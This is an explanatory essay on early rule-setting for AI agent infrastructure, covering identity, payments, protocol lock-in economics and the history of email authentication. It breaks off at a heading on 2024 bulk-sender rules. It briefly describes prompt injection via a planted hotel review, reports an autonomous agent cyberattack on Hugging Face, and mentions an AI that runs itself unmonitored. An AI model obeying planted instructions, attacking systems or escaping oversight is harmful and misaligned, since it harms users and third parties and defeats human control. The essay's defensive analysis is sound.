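# Setting norms for AI agent infrastructure before misuse becomes widespread

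## AI agents and the infrastructure around them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions in the world, such as browsing, buying or running code, with limited human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers the person typing to it, an agent also deals with third parties, like a travel site or a bank, that may not know they are dealing with software. Companies, standards bodies and governments are now writing rules for how agents connect to those third parties, identify themselves and pay, and for who is responsible when agents cause damage. How early these rules are needed, and who can enforce them, depends on what agents do and which systems they use to do it.

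*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots because agents act directly on the world, and from traditional programs because agents can work from vague instructions. Computer scientists have built agents for decades, mostly for narrow tasks. Recent agents run on language models and can attempt a much wider range of tasks, though not always reliably. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) compares them with older automation, such as trading bots and ad-buying platforms. Those systems pursued a fixed objective through a bounded set of moves, so an observer could mostly list in advance what they might do and how they might fail. Nobody can write such a list for an agent that picks its own intermediate steps. Tang and Saadé also warn against confusing this use of "agent" with the legal one, which means someone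 who has authority to act for a person or organisation, called the principal, and may bind that principal. Calling software an agent does not determine whether its purchases bind its user.

### Booking a trip

Suppose a user asks an agent for a flight from Manchester to Lisbon and a hotel room, all for under £900. The copy of the agent that starts up for this request has its own memory, history and tools. Chan and colleagues call this copy an agent instance. Another instance of the same model may be working for someone else at the same time, with different permissions.

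The agent checks the user's calendar and queries a flight-search service through interfaces built for software. It might use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 to connect AI systems to tools and data. The small hotel it chooses has no such interface, so the agent clicks through the hotel's website as a person would and reads the text there, including any that someone has planted for agents to find. A bigger chain might have its own agent answering enquiries, and the two agents could agree a late check-out. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, is a protocol for such exchanges.

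To pay, the agent can type the user's card number into a checkout form, but then the hotel can't tell who or what is buying. Digital Commerce 360 (2026), a trade publication, noted that this ambiguity complicates fraud detection and makes it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. The agent can instead use a payment method designed for machines, such as x402, which Cloudflare's *Investor Day* (2026) presentation describes. The agent asks for a page or a service and receives the web's status code 402, "payment required", along with a price. It signs a commitment to pay and asks again, and the network checks the payment before releasing anything. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of about a fifth of the web, counted two billion 402 responses a day in May 2026. These are requests for payment, and the number of payments that followed could be far smaller.

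If the agent books the trip for the wrong week, the user will want a refund, but the airline, the hotel, the card issuer and the agent's developer can each blame one of the others. Existing arrangements cover part of this problem. Banks void fraudulent transactions, and US federal law lets cardholders dispute fraudulent charges. But this charge isn't quite fraudulent, because the user did ask for a trip.

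### Driver training and traffic lights

Much AI safety research focuses on the agent itself, by training it to follow instructions or resist hostile input. Chan and colleagues call this a system-level intervention. They distinguish it from agent infrastructure, which they define as technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how agents interact with people, services and each other. The definition excludes memory and cloud computing, which an agent needs just to run. Chan and colleagues compare the two approaches to driver training and road safety features such as traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras, which usually complement each other.

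Infrastructure around AI agents can give businesses some control over agents they can't change. An airline, for example, can't retrain the agents that visit its site. It doesn't know who built most of them, and users may have modified some. But it can set conditions for doing business with them, and an agent that nobody will deal with can do less harm. Browsers already do something similar when they flag websites that lack an encrypted HTTPS connection. Chan and colleagues imagine a comparable warning for agents that lack certain safeguards.

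Much of the agent infrastructure that Chan and colleagues propose works more like a speed limit than a roundabout. A roundabout slows every car, whoever is driving, while a speed limit needs cameras and number plates to enforce it. Similarly, these proposals need someone to check the agent, and the agent has to be recognisable as one. Comparing them to a roundabout therefore makes them look slightly better than they are.

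The catalogue groups nine kinds of infrastructure by three functions. Attribution ties actions and information to particular agents or people, interaction covers how agents deal with others, and response covers detecting and repairing harm.

| Function | Kind | What it does | Familiar counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Links an agent or its actions to a legal person | Number plates |
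| Attribution | Certification | Makes, checks and revokes claims about an agent | Website security certificates |
| Attribution | Agent IDs | Identify a particular running agent and link to facts about it | Aircraft tail numbers |
| Interaction | Agent channels | Separate agent traffic from other traffic | Guest Wi-Fi networks |
| Interaction | Oversight layers | Flag risky actions and let someone step in | Card-fraud checks |
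| Interaction | Inter-agent communication | Lets agents message each other under common rules | Workplace chat |
| Interaction | Commitment devices | Enforce promises between agents | Escrow |
| Response | Incident reporting | Collects reports of harmful events and acts on them | Aviation safety reports |
| Response | Rollbacks | Void or undo an agent's actions | Reversal of a fraudulent payment |

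Chan and colleagues decline to rank the nine, but they point out that some depend far more than others on wide adoption. A firm can add an oversight layer to its own agents and benefit at once, even if no competitor follows. But an agent ID is useless for booking flights if no airline recognises it, and a messaging protocol works only if both sides use it. Agent channels appeal to users mainly while agents struggle with pages designed for people, so their advantage shrinks as agents improve.

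Agent infrastructure can also fail or cause harm once it is built. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often skipped the checks it claimed to make, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence from 2009 that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Identity binding can expose whistleblowers and others with good reason to stay anonymous, so Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary might hold the identity and release it only when needed. Easy rollbacks could make developers and users careless, since someone else would bear the consequences of their mistakes. Lock-in can make a flawed protocol hard to abandon once it is widely used.

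### Who writes the rules

The terms norm, protocol, standard and law all refer to rules and are easy to confuse. The question of whether the trip-booking agent should tell the hotel that it is an agent can illustrate the differences.

A norm is an expectation about conduct that parties follow whether or not it is written down or enforced. It is hardly a norm yet for agents to disclose that they are AI. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents, found that most do not do so by default, either to users or to third parties. One company can start a norm, though. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose that AI developers publish a "model deployment card", a regular report on how their models behave after release, and expect that if one did, the others would come under pressure to follow.

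A protocol is a shared set of technical rules that lets separate systems communicate. For an agent to prove its identity, both sides need a shared format for the proof. The Web Bot Auth protocol, for example, lets a merchant verify an agent's identity cryptographically before accepting an order. Individual companies have written many of the early agent protocols, including MCP and A2A.

A standard is a written specification that many parties agree to follow, by choice or by law, so one document can be both a protocol and a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains standards for the internet's underlying protocols, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains standards for the web. The W3C already hosts a group on web agents. Companies also set up foundations to maintain a specification, as Cloudflare did for x402 with the payments company Stripe and the cryptocurrency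 exchange Coinbase.

Laws come from governments and bind parties who never agreed to them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, includes a duty to inform people when they are interacting with an AI system. Chan and colleagues exclude laws from their definition of infrastructure and describe infrastructure as "a platform for policies and norms". If a system ties an agent to its user, a court can identify someone to summon, but it must still decide who should pay.

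Some of the rules that most affect agents fit none of the four words well. Cloudflare (2026) sorts automated visitors into search crawlers, training crawlers and agents acting in real time for a person. Since 15 September 2026, websites that newly join its network have blocked agents by default on pages that carry ads. A new travel blog with ads on its pages therefore blocks the trip-booking agent unless its owner changes the setting, while a booking page without ads is open to it. This is one company's product setting, but it has wide reach because the network is large. Cloudflare also has a stake in the result. At its investor day, it described a shift from protecting websites against bots to "monetizing trusted automated demand".

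### Misuse, hijacking and mistakes

People who call for rules on agents have different troubles in mind, and a rule that helps with one may do nothing for another.

In deliberate misuse, a person uses an agent to do harm, for instance to run telephone scams or open thousands of fake accounts. This person, the agent's principal, doesn't want to be identified, so a voluntary ID scheme won't catch them. Mandatory ID might, but only at places the agent has to use, such as a bank.

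An outsider can hijack an honest user's agent through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in something the agent will read, such as a hotel review, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The agent might then send the outsider the user's passport details, or pass the instructions on to other agents, like a computer worm. Tracing the agent only identifies its user, who is the victim. An oversight layer that stops unusual payments helps more, as does a separate channel for agents that a service can shut during an outbreak while still serving its human customers.

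Agents can also cause harm that neither the user nor an outsider intended. The harm can be small, as when an agent books the wrong week, or large, as in the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hadfield and colleagues describe that breach as a cyberattack that OpenAI's agents conducted autonomously. Investigators eventually traced the agents to OpenAI. Identification is most useful in cases like this, because a known company can fix the fault and pay for the damage. Hadfield and colleagues worry about a harder case, in which an AI with no human principal runs itself on poorly monitored machines and its victims have nobody to hold responsible.

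To the hotel, all three can look like the same strange order from an unfamiliar agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that some remedies, such as reversing a transaction, may first require an auditor to certify what happened, for example that a prompt injection occurred.

### How far agents have spread

Hadfield and colleagues open their article by citing Cloudflare figures that more than 50% of internet traffic is now non-human and that requests from AI agents have risen by more than 1,700%. The first figure is a share of traffic and the second is a growth rate, but the article presents them in one sentence, as though the rise were part of the 50%.

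Daily AI agent requests on Cloudflare's network grew 1,700%, an eighteenfold rise, between 1 June 2025 and 31 May 2026, according to the company's June 2026 investor presentation. This figure doesn't show what share of traffic comes from agents, and Cloudflare sells services for them.

The 50% figure comes from Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a Cloudflare blog post of July 2026. The threshold looks solid. Tyson (2026), in *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments*, reported that Cloudflare classed 57.5% of web requests as automated, and The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web* reports that the security firms Thales and HUMAN Security also put automated traffic above half. But Weiss and colleagues describe this as agent traffic crossing a historic threshold, which the figure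 doesn't support, because non-human traffic also includes search engines, crawlers gathering text to train models, and ordinary bots that have existed for decades.

Narrower counts give much smaller numbers. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which tabulates Cloudflare's public data, reports that fetches triggered by a user's request made up 3.66% of AI crawler requests between July and September 2026, double the 1.82% of a year earlier. Training crawlers accounted for 47.62%. Cloudflare relabelled this series twice in three months, which shifted the figures for training, but the figures for user requests held steady. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* summarises HUMAN Security's data for 2025 as showing that agents doing browser-style tasks made up about 1.7% of AI-driven traffic. The Next Web reports that agent activity grew by nearly 8,000% in a year, but it grew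 from a tiny base, so its share could still be that small.

These counts probably miss many agents. TechnologyChecker's figures cover crawlers that Cloudflare has verified, sorted by the purpose their operators declare, so they exclude agents that steer an ordinary browser without identifying themselves. The number of requests is also a poor measure of their consequences, since a purchasing agent can spend £900 with a single request, while a training crawler can fetch thousands of pages without changing any of them.

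Product releases have risen just as quickly. The AI Agent Index found that 24 of its 30 agents were first released or received major agentic updates in 2024 or 2025. It also found that browser agents operate at the upper levels of its autonomy scale and give users little chance to intervene during a task. Safety information has lagged behind. Of the index's 240 safety-related entries, 135 had no public information, and only four of the agents came with agent-specific safety evaluations. Consumers still seem willing to let agents shop for them. Hadfield and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy BCG in which 42% of consumers said they would let AI do all their shopping in at least one product category, though the survey measured intentions, not purchases.

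Nearly all of the indexed agents rely on one of three model families, GPT, Claude or Gemini, which gives three developers unusual influence over how agents behave. Open-source agents such as OpenClaw can weaken that influence, because users can run them on their own machines. If the model runs there too, no intermediary can watch what the agent does. By Cloudflare's count, OpenClaw gained more GitHub stars, a rough measure of developers' interest, in three months than the popular web toolkit React had in 13 years.

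## Why the timing of rules matters

Most of the infrastructure for AI agents is unfinished, and many people working on it want to set its rules now, before products and habits form around it. They expect the same rules to be far harder to introduce in a few years. This argument is much older than AI agents, and its best-known version also includes a reason for caution, which is that people who write rules early don't know how the technology will turn out.

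### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people rarely understand a technology's harms while they are still able to change it. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify a particular change. Later the effects are obvious, but by then "control has become costly and slow".

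Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's main example, the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the harms are well known, but so much else depends on cars that changing them means changing many other things too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the same dilemma, points out that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. Those same steps make the technology hard to change, so rules that wait for evidence are harder to put into effect.

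Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting, so he looked for ways to make later change easier. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes show up quickly, do little damage and take little time or money to fix. He favoured many small installations over a few huge ones, and low fixed costs where nobody knew what a remedy would cost. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) complain that scholars often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his argument. They also highlight his view that competition can make later change harder, because rivals who race to perfect one design stop looking for alternatives.

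His advice would favour agent IDs that expire after a year and that several registries can issue, rather than permanent IDs from one global registry. If the ID format turned out to leak personal data, the registries could let the old IDs lapse.

This flexibility costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and Croy objects that nobody can estimate the cost in advance. Someone who couldn't foresee air pollution in 1908 couldn't have priced the equipment to monitor it. A developer who wants the most correctable path therefore can't tell which path that is or how much flexibility to buy. Croy recommends only that developers keep some correctable options among those under development.

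Croy also doubts that the consequences of a new technology are always so hard to predict. The electric car was new in 1990, but its consequences were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. AI agents seem to fall in between. Banks and websites have a lot of experience with payment fraud, spam and fake accounts, but much less with software that chooses its own steps.

### The narrow policy window

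The economic historian Paul David applied a similar idea to technical standards in *Some New Standards for the Economics of Standardization in the Information Age* (1987). David studied network effects, in which a system becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. When two incompatible systems compete, each new user makes the one they choose slightly more attractive to the next. A small government intervention can change the outcome at the start, but the leader is soon so far ahead that only an enormous one would work. David called this brief early period a narrow policy window.

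During that period, public authorities are what David called "blind giants". They have the most power just when they know least about which system deserves support. Governments that backed the OSI networking standards, which then lost to the internet's protocols, were in roughly this position. People who invested in a losing system become "angry orphans", with equipment and skills that are no longer much use. With AI agents, an angry orphan might be a hotel chain that paid for a booking interface in a protocol that agent developers then dropped.

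David's advice resembles Collingridge's. A blind giant should try to stop any one system from becoming too entrenched, even if this sacrifices some efficiency, so that the window stays open until the giant can see better. In practice this can mean supporting whichever system is behind. This is awkward for anyone who wants a common protocol for agents soon, because the quickest way to get one is usually to back the leading system.

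### How a less secure protocol can win

The economist Brian Arthur worked out the mechanism in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). A small example based on his model shows why change gets harder the longer it is delayed.

Suppose businesses can choose between two protocols for dealing with agents. A business gets 10 units of value from the secure one or 8 from the less secure one, plus 0.1 for every business already using the protocol it chooses. Businesses choose in turn, and each takes whichever protocol is worth more to it at the time.

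If the less secure protocol leads by L users, its bigger network is worth an extra 0.1 × L, while the secure protocol's own advantage is worth 2. The next business therefore picks the secure one as long as 0.1 × L is less than 2, or until the lead reaches 20. Beyond that, it picks the less secure one, and so does every business after it, so the lead keeps growing. This is lock-in, a state in which most users would lose more than they gained by leaving a widely used system on their own.

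A government could still pay businesses to choose the secure protocol. When the lead is 220, the extra network is worth 22, so the subsidy must be 22 − 2 = 20, or twice what the secure protocol is worth by itself. Each business that accepts shortens the lead by one, which makes the next subsidy 0.1 smaller, and the government can stop paying once the lead is back to 20.

| Lead of the less secure protocol | Subsidy for the next adopter | Total subsidy to bring the lead back to 20 |
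|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 2 | 21 |
| 120 | 10 | 505 |
| 220 | 20 | 2,010 |

The subsidy per adopter rises in step with the lead, but the total subsidy rises much faster because the government also has to pay more adopters. If the government waits while the lead grows from 40 to 220, the total becomes about 96 times as large.

In this version, the less secure protocol needs a head start to spread, since every business would choose the secure one if both had equal numbers of users. In Arthur's own model, it can win without one, because two kinds of adopter with opposite preferences arrive in random order. Suppose half of the businesses care more about convenience, so that the less secure protocol is worth 10 to them and the secure one 8. The lead then moves up and down like a running count of heads against tails, until one protocol is 20 ahead and even businesses that would have preferred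 the other one join it. From an equal start, that takes about 400 adopters on average. If the less secure protocol starts 10 users ahead, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 75%.

The model is much simpler than reality. Its adopters choose once and use a single protocol, while a real hotel can support two or buy a converter. They consider only current adoption, while real firms also bet on which protocol will win, and Arthur noted that such bets can bring lock-in sooner. The model also leaves out large platforms, and one with a million merchants could decide the contest almost immediately by choosing a protocol. Finally, the model's protocols never change, but the leading protocol's developers might fix its security, and then nobody would have to switch.

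Two other omissions matter more for policy. The values in the model are private, so they exclude harm to outsiders, such as a guest whose passport details leak through a weak protocol. A result that suits every business can therefore still be bad for the public. The example also assumes that the government already knows which protocol is secure, whereas a blind giant might spend its 2,010 units on the wrong one.

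### The argument applied to AI agents

Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of internet law at Harvard, argued for early rules on agents in *We Need to Control AI Agents Now*, a July 2024 article in The Atlantic. He expanded on it that October in a podcast, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024). In his view, technologies seem to have two phases, "too early to tell" and "too late to do anything about it", and effort is better spent in the first. He compares AI models to asbestos, which was useful but ended up hidden inside buildings, where it was later hard to find and remove. Similarly, nobody keeps an inventory of the services that contain an AI model.

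Zittrain proposed three measures. Agents should owe their users a duty of loyalty, as a financial adviser does, so that a free shopping agent doesn't steer its user towards whichever shop pays it a commission. They should also stop after a set number of steps until a person restarts them. This idea comes from the internet's "time to live" rule, under which routers discard a packet of data once it has been passed on a set number of times, so that a misrouted packet can't circulate forever. Finally, messages from agents should carry a label, like a number plate, that shows an agent sent them and gives a way to reach whoever is behind the agent, without necessarily publishing a name. To encourage people to use labels, the law could cap their liability if a labelled agent causes harm.

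Timing matters more for some of these measures than for others. Legislators could impose a duty of loyalty long after agents become common, without changing any protocol. A label, like an agent ID, depends on wide recognition, so early agreement helps a lot. The step limit has a different problem because something has to count the steps. Routers do this for every packet that passes through them, but an agent may run on its owner's computer without anything counting its steps.

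Others have since made similar calls, though not always for the same reasons. The case for acting early rests on three claims: the infrastructure's design is not yet settled, it will be hard to change later, and people already know enough to choose well.

The best-supported claim is that the design is still open. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva wrote that agents were in their infancy but that the window of opportunity might soon close. In August 2026 Hadfield and colleagues still described the relevant protocols and standards as early-stage, and called the present a "critical period". Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* describes MCP as still developing its mechanisms for tool access, including an authorisation framework. *Preparing for AI Agent Governance*, a research agenda from the non-profit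 Partnership on AI, said that policymakers had time to prepare because unreliability and security problems had held back adoption. They now have less time because agent traffic has grown quickly.

A single deadline for all agent infrastructure could easily be too late for agent channels and too early for commitment devices. Chan and colleagues suggest that encouraging the use of agent channels could be time-sensitive, because channels become less appealing as agents improve. Work on commitment devices can wait, because they will be most useful once agents can negotiate complex agreements.

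SIPRI writes that adding safeguards to a widely used technology is "often costly and cumbersome", but gives no example. Chan and colleagues give an explanation much like Arthur's. A business that leaves a common protocol can lose important traffic, and it gains little until enough others leave too. They cite internet routing, where a more secure version has spread slowly despite well-known failures. Zittrain's asbestos comparison points to another difficulty, which is finding all the systems that need repair. Hadfield and colleagues say that choices made now will shape how agents affect the world, but they don't explain why those choices would be hard to correct later.

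Some companies might prefer change to be difficult. Chan and colleagues note that a restaurant can't move its Yelp profile to Google, and that an agent developer could similarly protect its position by making its reputation system incompatible with its rivals'. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) treats agents that serve dominant platforms as the industry's default path, and calls for open interoperability standards as one way to resist it. If that's right, a government that waits for better evidence also gives those platforms time to entrench themselves.

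The weakest of the three claims is that people know enough to choose. SIPRI points out that no framework requires or enables AI companies to test how their agents behave together, and its proposal for neutral test environments is mainly a request for evidence. Partnership on AI is more explicit, calling for trials under regulators' supervision before prescriptive rules and listing 12 main research questions and 45 narrower ones. CSET's *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* also found it "far from clear" how agents would develop, and recommended better measurement of what they can do. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty too, but think the case for agent IDs is already good enough to start with, using existing and proposed standards and no new legislation.

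Interactions between agents are especially hard to foresee. Zittrain describes two Amazon booksellers who apparently used software to set their prices. One charged 1% less than its rival, and the other charged about 30% more. Either rule makes sense alone, but together they raised the price by nearly 29% each round, until a book worth about $20 reached $2.4 million. At one round a day, that would take less than seven weeks. A regulator who had inspected either program beforehand would probably have found nothing wrong.

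Early rules are easiest to defend when the harm is familiar and the rule is easy to withdraw. One example is requiring an agent to show an expiring credential before it opens a bank account. A permanent code for how agents may bargain with each other would be harder to defend, because the harms are unfamiliar and the code would be hard to withdraw.

### Is harmful lock-in common?

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) presents the QWERTY keyboard as an inferior layout that won because of historical accidents. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), which re-examines the evidence that August Dvorak's rival layout was better. They found that the US Navy trial behind much of the Dvorak layout's reputation was badly flawed, and that Dvorak had probably been involved in it. A more careful government test in 1956 found no benefit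 from retraining typists.

Liebowitz and Margolis later distinguished three situations that people often confuse. People may have settled on one of several equally good options. They may have settled on one that looks bad in hindsight, though nobody knew better at the time. Or they may be stuck with a worse option even though they knew of a better one and switching would have been worth the cost. Only the last would justify intervention, and Liebowitz and Margolis found no convincing case of it in private markets. They argued that if a switch is worth its cost, somebody can make money by organising it, for instance by subsidising the first adopters.

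David continued the dispute in papers such as *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999). But *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000) describes path dependence as a property of contingent, non-reversible processes, and such a process can still end well. So even if past events determine which agent protocol becomes standard, the result won't necessarily be harmful.

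Agent protocols differ from keyboards because much of the harm from a weak protocol falls on outsiders, whereas a typist with a slow keyboard bears the loss personally. Those outsiders have no say in the choice and can't easily pool money for a better protocol, so no entrepreneur can profit from organising the switch. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves said that less was known about settings outside private markets, but their test is still fair. Anyone who says that a rule came too late should be able to show that a better rule was available, that people knew about it, and that it would have been worth the effort and expense.

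### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a US policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies without asking permission, unless someone can make a strong case that serious harm will follow. He worries mainly that rules based on worst-case scenarios prevent the best outcomes. That loss is easy to overlook, because nobody can count products that never existed. Courts, contracts, insurance and social pressure can deal with harm after it occurs, when the facts are clearer. Early rules can also protect large companies from competition by start-ups that can't afford compliance staff.

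The early internet is the best evidence for this view. It permitted anything not explicitly prohibited, and Zittrain concedes that this principle produced all of the internet's benefits as well as much of its trouble. *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, argues that techniques people already use with human agents should work for AI agents too. If so, much of the proposed infrastructure may be unnecessary.

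But courts and contracts work only if there is someone to hold responsible. A hotel can sue a human travel agent over fake bookings because it knows who the agent is, but it can't do the same when unlabelled software makes a thousand of them. Identification therefore supports the remedies Thierer prefers, and if it's voluntary, as with Zittrain's liability cap, nobody needs permission to build anything. The internet isn't permissionless for agents now, either. Cloudflare already blocks them by default on some pages, without a vote by any legislature. Thierer's objection is much stronger against rules that require official approval before an agent is released.

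### Software can be updated

One objection to comparisons with roads and traffic lights is that software is easier to correct. A developer can send a correction to a million devices overnight, while a council has to dig up a misplaced road. Few model families power the leading agents, so a handful of updates could reach most of them.

Agents may also be less prone to lock-in than older software. Chan and colleagues describe a proposal in which two agents start in ordinary language and then agree on a more efficient data format for the rest of their exchange. If agents can switch protocols this easily, a business loses little by leaving a popular one. In the worked example, the 0.1 per user would shrink towards zero, so the expensive subsidies would disappear.

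This is a good argument about software that one company controls, but a protocol between strangers is harder to update because both sides have to change. Suppose agents send hotels unsigned booking requests, and a new version of the protocol adds a signature to prove who sent them. If 70% of agents have upgraded, a hotel that insists on signatures turns away the other 30%. If it accepts both kinds, impostors can still send unsigned requests. To be fully protected, a hotel has to stop accepting unsigned requests, but each would rather its competitors did so first. Software that translates between the two versions can convert a date format, but it can't supply proof of identity that the sender never gave.

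A chokepoint, a small group of parties that an activity must pass through, can break this kind of deadlock. Browser makers did this by warning users about unencrypted websites, which gave site owners a reason to switch to encryption. A retrofit, a safeguard added after a system is in wide use, can therefore be fairly easy when someone can make everyone adopt it. Chan and colleagues recommend agreeing on procedures for updating agent infrastructure, which is close to what Collingridge advised.

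### Four questions for every case

Past technologies can help settle some of these disagreements, though the evidence is imperfect. People write histories of rules that failed conspicuously, while rules that worked from the start, like the time-to-live limit on internet packets, attract little attention. Nobody can rerun history to see what an earlier rule would have changed, either. Asking the same four questions of every case at least makes the cases comparable.

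1. When did the rule come, relative to adoption and to abuse? These can be years apart, so a rule can arrive before any known abuse and still be too late to change the design cheaply. Many rules also follow an accident, which may come at any stage of adoption.
2. Who could enforce it? A browser maker or a bank can refuse to deal with anyone who ignores a rule, while a committee that publishes a specification usually can't.
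3. What did later change cost? The costs include money, years of delay and lost traffic, and it matters who paid them. A cheap retrofit counts against the argument for acting early.
4. What did anyone measure afterwards? Compliance isn't the same as safety. Every hotel might check signatures while fraudsters simply move on to airlines.

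## Email and internet routing: identity added after the abuse

Email originally let anyone claim any address, and more than 40 years passed before the largest mailbox providers began rejecting bulk mail whose origin can't be verified. Workable ways to verify origin existed for about half of that time, but many senders adopted them only when Google and Yahoo required it in 2024. Internet routing, which determines the path data takes between networks, has followed a similar course.

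### Any sender, any address

Mail servers pass messages to each other using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which Jonathan Postel specified in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (1982). The sending server gives the sender's address, then the recipient's, and then the message. In Postel's sample session, the receiving server refuses mail for Green, who has no mailbox there, but accepts the sender's address with the reply "250 OK". Nothing in the procedure checks that the sender's address is genuine. Servers used the address mainly to return error reports, and a sender who gave a false one would only miss them.

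The message also contains a "From" line, which is the address the reader sees. SMTP doesn't require it to match the address the sending server gave, so a forger can fake either or both.

This design was reasonable for its time. As the security firm TrustedSec explains in *Real or Fake?*, the networks of 1981 loosely connected mainframes and minicomputers run by professional staff. Forgery was often a joke. Craig Partridge, an early email engineer, recalls that typing messages into a mail server by hand was "a great source of fun" in the 1970s and 1980s, and that "The Great God Almighty" was a common sender. Jack Haverty replied to Partridge on an internet history mailing list, in *Design choices in SMTP* (2023), with a more serious recent example, a forged demand for payment that appeared to come from Haverty's own address.

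By the mid-1990s, email had reached the general public, and spammers and fraudsters were forging sender addresses to make money. The first widely used remedy appeared about ten years later.

### Three retrofits and one forged message

Suppose a scammer pretending to be a hotel emails a guest and asks for card details. Three safeguards added to email later now make this harder. All three use the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory of domains such as the hotel's.

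The first is the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), which the IETF published in 2006. The hotel lists in DNS the servers that may send mail for its domain. The guest's mailbox provider looks up the list, finds that the scammer's server isn't on it, and can reject the message. But SPF checks the address that the sending server gave, not the From line, so the scammer can have the server give an address at the scammer's own domain, which has a valid SPF list, and put the hotel's address only in the From line. The message passes SPF and still looks to the guest as if the hotel sent it.

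With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), from 2007, the hotel's server signs each message with a private key, and anyone can check the signature against a public key in DNS. A valid signature proves that someone with the domain's key signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. The scammer doesn't have the hotel's key, but can send the message unsigned or sign it for the scammer's own domain. *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2015) points out that DKIM doesn't specify what a provider should do about a missing or invalid signature. Many honest senders didn't sign their messages, so a provider that rejected unsigned mail would have lost a lot of legitimate mail.

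A group of companies including Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and PayPal published the third retrofit in 2012. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) requires the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the one in the From line. It also lets the hotel publish a policy to do nothing about messages that fail, treat them as suspicious or reject them. The scammer's message passed SPF or DKIM only for the scammer's domain, so it fails DMARC. If the hotel's policy is "reject", the guest never sees the message. If it is "none", the message can still arrive unless an ordinary spam filter catches it.

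| Message to the guest | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine message from the hotel | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Forgery that gives the hotel's domain in both places | Fail | No signature | Fail |
| Forgery with the hotel's domain only in the From line | Pass, for the scammer's domain | Pass, for the scammer's domain | Fail |
| Message sent openly from a lookalike domain | Pass | Pass | Pass |

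Legitimate mail can fail these checks too. A server that forwards the hotel's message won't be on the hotel's SPF list, and a mailing list that adds a footer can break the DKIM signature.

### Voluntary adoption

How fast adoption looks depends on whether one counts messages or domains. Google's *Internet-wide efforts to fight email phishing are working* (2013, updated 2016) reported that SPF or DKIM authenticated 91.4% of the non-spam messages reaching Gmail in 2013 and 97.4% in 2016. But Durumeric and colleagues found that, among the million most popular web domains in April 2015, only 47% of those with mail servers had an SPF policy and about 1% had a DMARC policy. A few large providers send much of the world's mail, so their adoption covered most messages while most domains were still easy to forge.

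The count of domains is a better measure of exposure to forgery, because the forger chooses which domain to imitate. Google acknowledged that phishers were moving to domains without protection. Some of the protection was also weak. Durumeric and colleagues found that 29% of SPF policies were overly broad, authorising tens of thousands of addresses to send mail for the domain.

DMARC spread slowly at first. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found it on 46,159 of the top million domains in 2017. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) put the number at 458,467 by July 2026. The two counts use different lists of popular domains, but that can't explain a tenfold rise.

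As with the unsigned booking requests in the earlier example, senders and mailbox providers each had reason to wait for the other. The protocols' weaknesses also hindered adoption. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) describes a survey sent to 4,000 email administrators. Those who responded knew about the technical flaws in all three protocols. The researchers also sent a forged message to their own Yahoo account, and it reached the inbox without a warning.

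Yahoo had shown in April 2014 how much a large provider could do alone. Attackers had stolen data on who corresponded with whom, and were sending people phishing messages that appeared to come from their friends' Yahoo accounts. Yahoo responded by publishing a "reject" policy for its domain. *Yahoo to Expand Use of Strict DMARC Policy* (2015) quotes a Yahoo executive as saying that these attempts "were nearly stopped in their tracks" overnight. AOL adopted the same policy later that month. Much of the harm fell on mailing lists, because other providers began rejecting messages that Yahoo users had posted to them. Yahoo's policy also protected only Yahoo's own addresses, so a hotel that had published no policy remained unprotected.

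### The 2024 rules for bulk senders

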